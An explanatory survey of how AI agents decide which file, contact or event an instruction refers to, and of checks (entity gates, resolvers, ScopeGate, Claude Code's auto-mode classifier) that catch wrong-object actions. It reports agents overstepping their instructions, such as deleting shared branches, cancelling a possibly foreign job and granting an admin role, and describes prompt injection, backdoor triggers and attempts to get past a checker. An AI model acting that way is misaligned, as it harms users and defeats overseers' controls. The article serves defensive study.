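# Checking AI agents when they decide which object an instruction refers to

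## How an agent gets from "that file" to a particular file

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software as well as writing text. Some agents call tools, which are functions such as "search files" or "send email" that a program runs for the model. Others look at a picture of a screen and move a pointer over it. People instruct both kinds in ordinary language. A person writes "that file", "Alex" or "tomorrow's sync", but the software needs a file number, an email address or a position on the screen, so the agent has to work out which object the person means before it can act. If it picks the wrong one, it can carry out the kind of action the user wanted and still delete a document somebody needed or send a contract to a stranger. Developers and researchers place safety checks against this error at different points between the user's words and the final effect, so this section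 first describes the steps in between.

### One request, step by step

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies agents that work with email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. One request it discusses is "delete the old launch plan", in which "the old launch plan" is a mention, meaning words in an instruction that refer to something. A mention doesn't have to contain any part of the object's name. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) studies references in software developers' chats. It gives examples that identify a thing by what it did ("the change that caused token refresh to break"), by when it appeared ("the ticket that was opened a few minutes ago") or by exclusion ("but not the one Alice opened").

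Next the agent searches for candidates, the objects that the mention could refer to. For example, the user's Google Drive might hold three documents: "Launch plan", last edited in March; "Launch plan v2", edited in June; and "Launch plan (old)", a copy that a colleague edited last week. Babu and Indukuri write C(m, S) for the candidates of a mention m, where S is the current state of the files, contacts and other records. They call a mention ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has considered the instruction and the records' details.

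The list of candidates an agent sees may differ from the candidates that exist. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool, a tool that opens a single record, and one irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation. Some versions of the search tool returned every matching record, and others returned only the first.

The agent then links the mention to one concrete object, and this link is called a binding. In the example, an agent that goes by dates binds "the old launch plan" to the March document, while an agent that goes by titles binds it to the copy marked "(old)". Both readings are sensible, but the user meant at most one of them. In many agents, the model goes straight from the instruction to a tool call without recording this choice separately, so the binding first becomes visible as an argument in that call.

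In Google Drive, the delete call identifies its target only by file ID, according to Google's reference documentation, so the call doesn't include the title, the date or the word "old". A name would not always identify a single file, because Drive allows several files to share one. In a forum thread, *Unable to move Native Google Docs of the same name*, a user of rclone, a program that copies files between cloud services, reported moving three documents with the same name and finding only one afterwards. The user suspected that rclone used the file names and ignored the IDs.

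In the last step, the operation takes effect. Drive's delete call permanently removes the file without moving it to the trash. If the ID belongs to a folder, the call also deletes everything inside that the user owns. Drive also has a trash, from which users can restore files within 30 days. If the agent chose the wrong file, the user can therefore recover it in a few clicks if the agent moved it to the trash, but loses it if the agent used the delete call.

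### The same request on a screen

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets Claude models operate a desktop. Its documentation describes a loop in which the application sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with one or more actions, and the application performs them and reports back, usually with a new screenshot. The model specifies a click only by its position, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down.

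A screen agent told to "delete the old launch plan" would open the list of files, read the titles in the screenshot, choose a row and predict a point inside it. The agent can only choose from the files on screen, so if three launch plans are visible and a fourth is further down the list, it can't consider the fourth until it scrolls.

Researchers use the term "grounding" for finding the place on the screen that a description refers to. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) defines the single-step version as predicting the coordinates (x, y) of the target element from a screenshot and a query in words. Earlier screen agents worked more like tool callers, since developers broke the screen into a list of buttons and fields and had the model pick one by its ID. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) reports that the field has since moved to models that output coordinates directly.

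Anthropic's *Browser use tool* accepts both styles. Claude can click a coordinate or pass back a reference such as "ref_2", a label the application has attached to one element of the page. The reference stays with its element when the layout shifts, but it expires when the tab loads another page or the page's structure changes materially. A coordinate isn't tied to an element, so the click lands on whatever is at that point at the time.

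A screen agent that clicks by coordinate has to link the mention to a row and then the row to a point, and either link can be wrong. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) classifies these failures separately. It counts a failure as a grounding error only if the model identifies the correct target in its reasoning and the click then misses it. Failures where the agent meant to click the wrong thing go in a different category. In one example of this, the agent should be working on the second page of a document but clicks the thumbnail of the third.

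Where an agent's clicks land can help developers work out what went wrong. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), clicks that all land off to one side suggest, among other things, that the screenshot's real size differs from the size the developer declared. A click on the wrong element suggests an ambiguous instruction, such as "click Submit" on a page with several such buttons, or similar-looking elements nearby. A single failed step can still be hard to diagnose, and *Tactile* (2026) lists a stale view, an ambiguous target, a coordinate conversion error and misplaced focus among the possible causes. Prevention depends on the cause, because asking "which launch plan?" would not help an agent that had picked the right row but clicked the one below it.

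### Right tool, wrong object

Babu and Indukuri describe an executed action by its tool t, its bindings, and its remaining arguments, such as the text of an email. Let t* be the right tool for the request, e the object the agent acted on, and e* the object the user meant. The tool and the object can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | Object right (e = e*) | Object wrong (e ≠ e*) |
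|---|---|---|
| Tool right (t = t*) | The agent deletes the old launch plan | The agent deletes the current launch plan |
| Tool wrong (t ≠ t*) | The agent shares the old launch plan | The agent shares the current launch plan |

In a wrong-object action, the agent chooses the right tool (t = t*) but the wrong entity (e ≠ e*). Babu and Indukuri call this an entity binding failure. A test that checks only whether the agent picked the deletion tool and supplied a valid ID will not detect this error. Screen actions can be scored in the same two parts. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026) counts a prediction as correct only if the action type matches and the centre of the predicted box lies inside the true target's box.

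The definition is easier to apply in a laboratory than in use. A tester can write down the intended object, e*, in advance. A check running beside a live agent doesn't have access to e*, so it has to rely on evidence such as the user's words, the dates and owners of files, and earlier messages. When that evidence doesn't single out one object, Babu and Indukuri count any concrete action as unsafe, even if the agent guesses correctly.

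Many instructions contain several mentions, and the action is right only if the agent binds every one correctly. For k mentions, the action fails if eᵢ ≠ eᵢ* for at least one i from 1 to k. "Send Alex the latest launch document" has two mentions, and sending the correct document to the wrong Alex is still a leak. An agent that binds each mention correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets three mentions all right about 86% of the time (0.95³). Real errors are probably not independent, because an agent that has mistaken which launch the user is talking about may well pick both the wrong document and the wrong colleague.

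### Where the ambiguity comes from

An unclear object is a different problem from an unclear goal. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of agent failures and names the two problems separately. "Context ambiguity" is when an agent knows it should click but cannot tell which button. "Ambiguous goal" covers cases like a music student saying "this is too slow", which may refer to the playback, the pace of learning or the timing of a segment. The paper lists clicking the wrong button separately, as a fault of execution.

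Babu and Indukuri built their test tasks around the common ways it can be unclear which object a user means. Two colleagues may share the name Alex, or a document may exist in several versions or beside others with similar titles. Sometimes the date distinguishes the candidates, as with one meeting in a recurring series; agents in their tests sometimes rescheduled an internal launch meeting when the user meant the launch event itself. Customer databases hold near-duplicate records, such as separate accounts for a company and its subsidiary. A project also often appears in several systems, so "the launch" matches a folder, a calendar entry and a ticket. In most of these cases, an agent can find the right object by checking owners, dates or earlier messages.

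Other requests have no answer that the agent could look up. If two old launch plans exist and nothing in the instruction or the records favours either, only the user can say which one to delete. Babu and Indukuri call this true ambiguity. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, use a conversational example to show the difference between a clear reference and an ambiguous one. After a passage about a helicopter and a drum, "it" in the question "Why can it fly?" can sensibly mean only the helicopter. If the passage also mentions an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl.

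The models that Ellinger and Groh tested, which are now old, answered the first kind of question correctly more than 90% of the time. On the second kind, GPT-4o reached 81% in English, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13%. When models failed, it was usually because they committed to one reading. The study counted an answer as correct if it covered both the helicopter and the owl. An agent deleting files can't safely do the same, because covering both readings would mean deleting both plans.

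Whether more lookups can identify the right object also depends on the tools. Zhao and colleagues point out that if every lookup available to the agent returns the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent cannot learn from its tools that the request is ambiguous.

### Honest mistakes and steered bindings

An attacker can also cause an agent to act on the wrong object. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared document, and the agent may treat them as directions. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives a changed transfer recipient as one possible result, and notes that a file change the user requested and one the attacker wants both use a tool that modifies data. Anthropic's documentation for both of its screen tools warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they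 conflict with the user's.

In the running example, the agent might open a shared note while comparing candidates and read there that the "old launch plan" is the file with a certain ID. If the agent deletes that file and the user meant another, the result fits the definition, because t = t* and e ≠ e*. The definition therefore covers both mistakes and attacks. A mistaken agent tends to choose an object that resembles the intended one, and a check can look for that resemblance as a warning sign. An attacker, however, picks the target for its value, and the planted text can make an ambiguous request look clear by giving one definite answer.

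The cases differ in provenance, a record of whether a value came from the user's own words, a contact list, or a page that anyone could have written. *ToolFence* (2026) uses such a record to deal with, among other things, an injection that stays within a payment tool. The wider pattern has an older name in security research, the confused deputy, which is a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

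### Four places for a check

The software that searches for candidates can include a check. It can list every match, or withhold an identifier until the request matches only one record. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a customer lookup required the user's street and returned an account only when the street matched.

A check can be applied when the agent links a mention to a particular object, so that the mention counts as resolved only if the evidence favours one candidate clearly enough. Babu and Indukuri built such a check, which they call an entity-aware action gate. If no candidate is clear enough, the gate has the agent ask the user or hold back.

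A checker can read a finished tool call, including the tool's name and all the arguments, just before the call runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes one such checker, ScopeGate, which refuses a call if a restricted argument, such as an account, destination or web address, is not on an approved list.

The system that stores an object can use that object's permissions to check who may do what to it. Google Drive, for example, lets users delete a file from a shared drive only if they are organisers of the folder that contains it.

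## The case for a check when the object is chosen

An agent can make a call to delete the wrong file that still looks correct. The user asked for a deletion, the tool is the deletion tool, and the ID belongs to a real file that the agent may delete. Nothing in the call shows whether that file is the March launch plan or the copy that a colleague edited last week. Babu and Indukuri use calls like this one to argue for an earlier check. In office work, they argue, the harm often depends on who or what the agent acts on, so testing only the choice of tool and the format of the arguments misses much of the danger.

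The argument also depends on timing. While the agent is choosing, the software has the competing candidates available, along with their owners, dates and recent activity. Afterwards, the call usually carries a single ID, and a checker that reads only the call would have to repeat the search to find the others. Checking at the moment of choice also lets the agent ask a better question, such as whether the user means the Alex on the launch team or the one in customer success, because it already has the details that distinguish them.

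### How the gate works

Babu and Indukuri's entity-aware action gate runs after the agent has picked a tool and before the call executes. Each tool lists the types of object it requires or accepts. An email tool requires a person as recipient and can also take a thread and attached documents, while a tool for cancelling meetings requires a calendar event. The call can't run until every required slot holds an identified object of the right type, so the model can't put a bare name such as "Alex" where an identifier belongs. This check alone does little to prevent actions on the wrong object, because the wrong Alex is also a person with an identifier.

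For each mention m, the gate collects candidates by comparing names, meanings, dates, owners and the earlier conversation. This search should include even doubtful matches, because later steps can discard them but can't recover a candidate that the search missed. Each candidate e then gets a score s(m, e, S) between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the user's words, given the current records S. The scores can come from a language model, a set of rules or both.

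Let ê be the candidate with the highest score and e₂ the runner-up. The mention counts as resolved only if s(m, ê, S) > τ and s(m, ê, S) − s(m, e₂, S) > δ. The threshold τ stops the agent from acting on a weak match just because the alternatives are weaker, and the margin δ stops it from acting when two candidates fit almost equally well.

The gate also records the evidence for each binding, such as a document's title, owner and last edit. Someone can use this record to audit the choice later, and the agent can use it to word a question. If every mention is resolved and every required slot is full, the call runs. Otherwise the agent asks or holds back. The published algorithm stops at the first unresolved mention, so "send Alex the launch document" could take two rounds of questions if there are two Alexes and two launch documents.

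### The rule with invented scores

Babu and Indukuri don't give values for τ and δ, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Take τ = 0.70 and δ = 0.15. For "delete the old launch plan", suppose the March document scores 0.81 and the copy marked "(old)" scores 0.76. Both pass the threshold, but the lead is only 0.05, so the agent asks which one the user means. (The two scores add up to more than 1 because each measures how well one file fits, and two files can both fit well.)

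If the user says "delete the old launch plan, the one from March", the scores might be 0.88 and 0.31. The lead is now 0.57, so the agent deletes the March document.

Now suppose the user meant a different launch plan from March, stored in a shared drive that the search didn't cover. The two files it found still score 0.88 and 0.31, so the agent deletes the wrong file without pausing. The rule compares only the candidates it receives, so it can fail when the search misses another matching file.

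### What the test found

Babu and Indukuri tested the idea on 60 office tasks with five models: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. None of these models is current. Each model did every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

Four methods had no gate. The direct agent received the instruction, the records and the tools, and produced a tool call. Two others narrowed the choice of tools, one to those relevant to the instruction and the other to those needed for the next step. The fourth gave the model a list of retrieved candidates. Of the two gated methods, the "confidence gate" let the agent act only if the chosen object had enough support compared with the other candidates. The stricter version also required the right object types and a provenance record, and it narrowed the choice of tools.

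No method ever picked the wrong tool. The percentages below are Babu and Indukuri's, and the counts follow from 300 runs per method.

| Method | Correct action | Wrong object | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 222 (74.0%) | 78 (26.0%) | 0 |
| Tools narrowed by relevance | 225 (75.0%) | 72 (24.0%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Tools narrowed to the next step | 223 (74.3%) | 77 (25.7%) | 0 |
| Candidates retrieved | 222 (74.0%) | 78 (26.0%) | 0 |
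| Confidence gate | 95 (31.7%) | 0 | 205 (68.3%) |
| Gate with provenance | 78 (26.0%) | 0 | 222 (74.0%) |

Retrieving the candidates made no difference to the error rate. This supports one part of the argument, that an agent needs both a list of candidates and a rule for when to act.

The errors came from a few kinds of task. Agents without a gate never chose the wrong object when the request was unambiguous or when the task involved document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. They were wrong in 20% of runs when people shared a name or a project appeared in several systems. The direct agent was wrong every time on tasks that depended on dates and on tasks with no recoverable answer.

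Readers can work out from the percentages how many tasks of each kind there were. Of the direct agent's 78 errors, 40 came from eight date tasks, 25 from five truly ambiguous tasks and 13 from the name and cross-system tasks. All five models disagreed with the answer key on the eight date tasks, which account for just over half of the errors. The models may handle dates badly, or the wording of those tasks may have pointed to a different calendar event from the one in the key. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that other annotators might disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

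The gate prevents more correct actions than the headline result suggests. The confidence gate prevented 78 wrong actions (26 percentage points), but it completed only 95 tasks correctly, compared with 222 for the direct agent, a net loss of 127 (42 points). The stricter gate completed 144 fewer tasks correctly than the direct agent and prevented no more errors than the confidence gate. Only 25 of the confidence gate's 205 deferrals were on ambiguous tasks, and the other 180 were on tasks with a correct object in the answer key.

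Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report an over-clarification rate of 0.0% for both gates. They count a needless question only if it comes on a task they labelled unambiguous. If a folder holds two versions of a document and the dates show which one the user wants, asking which one doesn't count. The direct agent made no errors on four kinds of task, which made up 170 runs. The confidence gate completed only 95 runs in the entire test, so it must have held back in at least 75 of those 170.

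An agent that always asked would also have made no wrong-object actions, so the zero is weak evidence by itself. But the confidence gate did better than chance, since an agent that held back at random in 68.3% of runs would still have acted on the wrong object about 25 times. The gate could distinguish risky requests from safe ones to some extent, but it was far too cautious for most office work.

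### Would agents ask if they could?

The methods without a gate had to produce a concrete action, so the direct agent could not pass the five truly ambiguous tasks. Those tasks account for 25 of its 78 errors. Babu and Indukuri accept that different prompts or explicit rules about asking might have made the ungated agents safer.

The same two researchers, Suresh Babu and Indukuri, later tested agents that could ask, in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026). At every step, the reply format let agents act, ask or defer. The test included 40 workflows in which the records could not settle which object the user meant. In 320 runs of these workflows across eight models, the agents still took 571 actions on an object they had guessed.

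More recent models also ask less often than they could. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents video from a wearable camera and had them carry out the wearer's requests on simulated shopping, video and map sites. In 68 of the tasks that combined several difficulties, the request could refer to more than one thing in view, and the agent could ask a question that would settle which one was meant. Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer in 26 of these tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 9.

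Gemini still finished 53 of the 68 correctly, so it succeeded at least 27 times without an answer, by guessing or using later footage. The agents had little reason to ask, because the benchmark gave full credit for a lucky guess and each question used up one of their limited steps. A wrong item in a simulated shopping cart also has no real consequences. Permission to ask therefore probably can't replace a gate, although neither test compares a gate with a firm instruction to ask whenever two candidates fit.

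### A model checking its own choice

The gate in the 60-task test was itself close to such an instruction. Babu and Indukuri used structured prompts that had the model compare the candidates and act only if its choice had enough support. No separate program calculated scores and compared them with τ and δ, so the model that chose the object also judged whether the choice was safe, and a single misunderstanding could affect both decisions.

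*Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) describes how an agent can confirm its own mistake. The paper covers agents that decide whether two records describe the same person or company, but the problem applies equally to an instruction like "email Alex about the launch". An agent that assumes Alex is Alex Chen may search Chen's messages, find the launch mentioned there and take this as proof. Another Alex's messages might mention the launch too, but the agent never opens them. Beránek proposes letting agents reason from any evidence but requiring separately vetted evidence before they make a lasting change. He has not implemented or tested the design.

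Suresh Babu and Indukuri's follow-up measured how much a second reading reduces wrong actions. They planted a false note in the agent's history saying the agent had already identified a particular wrong object, then counted the wrong actions over 1,280 workflow runs. Without a check, there were 907. When the same model did a second reading before each action, using only the user's original phrase and the list of candidates, the number fell to 261. When Amazon's small Nova Micro model did the second reading for every agent, it fell to 189, close to the 180 with a checker that was given the right answer.

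One row of the results suggests that the checker doesn't have to be a different model from the agent. When Nova Micro was the agent, the "different" checker was also Nova Micro, and wrong actions still fell from 208 to 1. The checker's advantage in that case was that it didn't see the history with the false note.

The set-up favours this kind of recheck because the planted error was in the material that the second reader didn't see. If the records themselves are misleading, as they may have been in the calendar tasks, the error will affect both readings. The recheck also didn't prevent guessing, because the software let the original action go ahead even when the second reader answered that a request was ambiguous. A binding check would have to stop there and ask for clarification. Needless questions also rose, from 743 without a check to more than 2,000 with either kind of recheck.

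The follow-up also tests multi-step work, while the first test covered only single actions. In longer work, a developer might run the gate once, save the result and reuse it for every later mention of "it" or "that account". When Suresh Babu and Indukuri saved the planted wrong object in this way, wrong actions rose from 907 to 2,746, and from 52 to 442 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some increase was inevitable because the software told the agent to keep using the wrong object. But agents also made mistakes when they worked out the reference afresh each time. In runs without a planted error, agents that began with the right object later switched to another in 18% of workflows. A gate for multi-step work therefore has to run again before consequential actions, starting from the user's original words.

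### Scores that developers can test

A developer can measure how consistent a model's choices are instead of relying on its self-assessment. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) does this for agents that click on a screen. It has the model predict the same click ten times and groups the predicted points into regions. It then calculates an uncertainty score from the gap between the two leading regions and how widely the predictions spread. If the ten points are split between two identical "Delete" buttons, for example, the score is high.

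Wang and colleagues set the system's cut-off using examples with known answers. For each possible cut-off, they calculate an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the true error rate, which is the share of accepted clicks that are wrong. They then choose the loosest cut-off that keeps this bound below a limit set by the user. Clicks that are too uncertain go to a stronger model. Working this way, the small model Holo1.5-7B and Gemini 3 Pro together reached 58.7% accuracy on a hard test that uses professional software, compared with 52.4% and 53.3% separately.

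Two of their findings matter for any rule with a threshold and a margin. First, the gap between the top two candidates was a poor guide for some models. For GUI-Actor-2VL-7B, it separated right clicks from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, while the combined score worked well. Second, some wrong clicks look certain because the model repeatedly clicks the same wrong button, and no cut-off removes them. For GTA1-7B, no cut-off could guarantee even an error rate below 42%. These are small models on a difficult test, so current agents should do better, but the calibration did show before deployment which error limits could not be guaranteed. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples resemble the work the agent will do, and a company's shared drive may look very different from a benchmark.

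### Making the choice visible

A gate can run only if the software can detect when the agent is choosing an object. This was easy in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's follow-up, because the agents had to fill in a separate field for each binding. Many agents record no such choice before they write the call, so the surrounding software has nothing to trigger the gate.

In one case in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent had to submit a filtered bibliography. It looked up the task's details and received the identifier "cites_filtered_v3", but wrote "cset_filtered_61" in the call. The test's evaluator blocked the submission. There was no ambiguity for the agent to notice, so a gate that waited for it to report doubt would not have helped. In an example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a user asked Qwen3-8B to email "Mom" but gave no address, and the model sent the message to mom@example.com.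 After further training, the model asked for the address.

An agent can also resolve an ambiguous mention with a rule it wrote itself. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes guidelines for itself after failures. After one failure, in which it passed names to an email tool that needed addresses, it wrote a guideline to look up the contacts and, if several matched, pick one by exact name, same city or most recent contact. It would log the choice and ask only if the match was still ambiguous. The log is useful to an auditor, but the agent would rarely ask, because "most recent contact" will nearly always single out one match.

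Software can try to reconstruct the agent's choice of object from the finished arguments. The method in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compares each value with the user's words and with earlier tool results, and assigns low trust to a value of unclear origin in a sensitive argument. This should catch an invented address for Mom. It can't distinguish between two Alexes in the same contact list, because both addresses have equally good origins.

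A more reliable arrangement is for tools to accept only handles, which are short codes issued by a separate resolver. To delete a file, the agent would first pass "the old launch plan" to the resolver. The resolver would search, apply the threshold and margin, and return either a question for the user or a handle for one file. The deletion tool would reject anything else, even a real file ID that the model wrote itself. Every binding would then go through a step where the software has access to the candidates.

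Apple's Siri has long had a resolving step, which apps and the assistant share. In a talk, Apple engineers divide each request into three steps called resolve, confirm and handle. If the user wants to message a contact who has home, mobile and work entries, Siri asks which to use and continues only once the recipient is resolved. According to Apple's *INIntentResolutionResult* documentation, each detail of a request gets its own result, which can be a success, a request to confirm, a choice among several values or a missing value. In Apple's newer framework, the system can use an app's own search to turn spoken words into one of the app's objects, according to *Entity queries*. An Apple engineer explains in the forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri may ask the user to choose between objects before the app's code runs.

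A resolving step doesn't guarantee a careful choice. Apple advises developers to aim for successful resolutions and to fill gaps from a person's past behaviour, such as by reusing earlier workout goals. That is sensible for a workout, but if an agent chose email recipients the same way, a message to "Alex" would go to whichever Alex the user wrote to last.

The model can also choose the object itself by rewording the user's phrase in its request to the resolver. If it turns "the old launch plan" into a search for "Launch plan (old)", the resolver finds one exact match and issues a handle. Passing on the user's original phrase prevents this, but to interpret "it" or "that file", the resolver also needs the earlier conversation, including any mistakes the agent made there.

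Screen agents need another method, since a click has no argument that could hold a handle. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes one that hides the choices until the agent has identified its target. In one example, the agent had to send a sales report to a colleague called Lisa Wong, and the inbox also contained a message from a lookalike address. An unprotected agent replied to the impostor. The protected agent saw an inbox with every sender and subject masked. It had to look up Lisa's address in a trusted contact list, then call a function that revealed only the message from that address. It completed the task correctly. If the contact list had contained two colleagues named Lisa Wong, the agent would still have needed to ask which one the user meant.

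## The case for a check on the finished tool call

A tool call is easier to find than the moment when an agent chooses an object. An agent can search, compare and misread without changing anything, but to delete a file or send an email, it must submit a call that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Software between the agent and its tools can therefore check each proposed action and block the bad ones, whatever caused them.

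### One check for several causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. Text planted in a file or web page can hijack an agent. A model might also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this in practice. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action.

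The main advantage of a call check is its breadth. Suppose an agent correctly identifies the file that "the old launch plan" refers to, deletes it, and then decides to delete four other drafts in the same folder. A binding check would have approved the first file but might never run on the others, because the user's instruction doesn't mention them. A call check would run before each deletion and could stop it.

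In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, David Mellafe Zuvic extends the argument to tampered models. An attacker can train a hidden trigger into a model so that a certain phrase makes it send money to the attacker's account. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to find such triggers in a model's weights. But a tampered model and an untampered model that has read a malicious email would both propose the same payment, and a single rule about permitted accounts blocks it in both cases.

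The argument assumes that the check covers every route to an effect. An agent might delete a file through a storage service, a shell command or a script it has just written, and a rule written for one route may not match the others. To address this, *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a mandatory checkpoint that puts agents' actions into one standard form before applying any policy. *Faramesh* also argues that logs alone can't show afterwards why a system permitted an action, so the checkpoint has to record the reason for each decision at the time.

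### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Developers usually limit an agent first by choosing its tools. An agent with no refund tool can't issue a refund. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, where "capability" means a tool available to the agent. Once the agent has a refund tool, capability gating doesn't limit which payment it refunds or how much it pays out. Someone still has to decide whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed for this user in this session, a decision known as per-call authorisation.

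A format check can't detect that a tool call names the wrong object. In Mellafe Zuvic's example, an agent should pay the account "acct_MERCHANT_001" but proposes "acct_ATTACKER_999", which is also a correctly formatted account name.

In June 2026 he examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of them checked the values in the model's tool call against a policy before running the call and refused it if the check failed.

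LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the shape of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but they can't rely on those functions' return values to block it. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the types of action and the powers of the access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplied. The audit covered only default behavior, and developers can add their own checks or human approval to all three. It didn't cover any checks on Stripe's servers.

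It can also be unclear how much a human approval covers. If a user approves one email, the software could record permission to send emails or permission to send to that address. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compares policies for this. Under the broad policy, approving an operation can authorise later uses of it with other arguments and on other objects. Under the narrowest, an action runs without asking the user only if existing permissions cover every object it touches. Sending Alex the launch plan would then need permission for both Alex's address and that document, and a call that left out an object's identity would not match any permission by default.

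### ScopeGate's fixed rules

Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, makes the decision without a language model. It takes the tool's name and arguments and applies rules in a fixed order:

1. **Scope.** The tool must be in the policy.
2. **Allowed values.** Each restricted argument k must have a value in its approved set Aₖ.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payment tools, the amount a must be a finite number with 0 ≤ a ≤ the ceiling.
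4. **Repeat protection.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default deny.** A call runs only if it has passed every earlier rule, and any error counts as a refusal.

An operator writes the approved sets and ceilings in advance, and they stay the same for the whole conversation. No part of them may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the model could add accounts to the approved set, misleading text that caused it to propose a bad payment could also cause it to approve the account.

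How much a developer needs this protection depends partly on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, while GPT-4o-mini, an old model, did so every time.

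He then tried to get unauthorised calls past ScopeGate. It refused all 48 prepared attempts, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and values of the wrong type. The same set had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. NaN never counts as greater than the ceiling, so the payment went through.

He also gave the model GLM-5.2 forty attempts to get past the checker and told it the reason for each refusal. Twenty-nine attempts were unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a simulated payment task, another model, Latam-GPT, attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials without success. In a separate control test, all ten legitimate calls went through.

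These results show that the program enforces its lists, at least against the attacks tried. They don't show whether an operator can write a useful list. The payout test had only one correct account, but a person with three launch plans may be entitled to delete any of them. All three IDs would then belong on the list, and ScopeGate would let the agent delete the wrong one. The same problem arises with two customers who are both eligible for refunds. The list can reduce the number of objects an agent can harm, and the money ceiling limits the loss from a mistaken refund. But the rules don't consider what the user said in the conversation, which is often the only evidence of which approved object the user meant.

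### A classifier that reads the user's request

Auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does use the conversation. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default on several plans in August after tests that included a study of 1,053 people, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

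Claude Code runs file reads and searches without sending them to the classifier. It does the same with edits inside the project folder, which developers can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier unless a narrower rule already permits them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage receives the same material and generates reasoning before a verdict. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They are instructed to treat what the user asked for as authorised, and anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

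Anthropic illustrates this with cases adapted from its incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, kept on a developer's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job". The agent queried a cluster of shared computers, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

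Anthropic designed auto mode to block both actions. The classifier can block the call without working out which job the user meant, because the agent chose a target the user hadn't named and a mistake would be hard to undo. By the same reasoning, it should also block the call when the agent has found the right job. The task can continue after a block, because Claude receives the refusal and can look for a safer route or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

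Sometimes the call itself shows that the object is wrong. In a later incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A checker can compare a role's known powers with the request, but it can't tell from an arbitrary job number whose job it is.

### How often the classifier is wrong

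Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on employees' ordinary tool calls, and misses on real cases of an agent overreaching and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

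The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 calls to about 40, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused the action or because someone flagged it later. If an agent cancelled the wrong job and nobody found out, that case would not be included.

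In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier could treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

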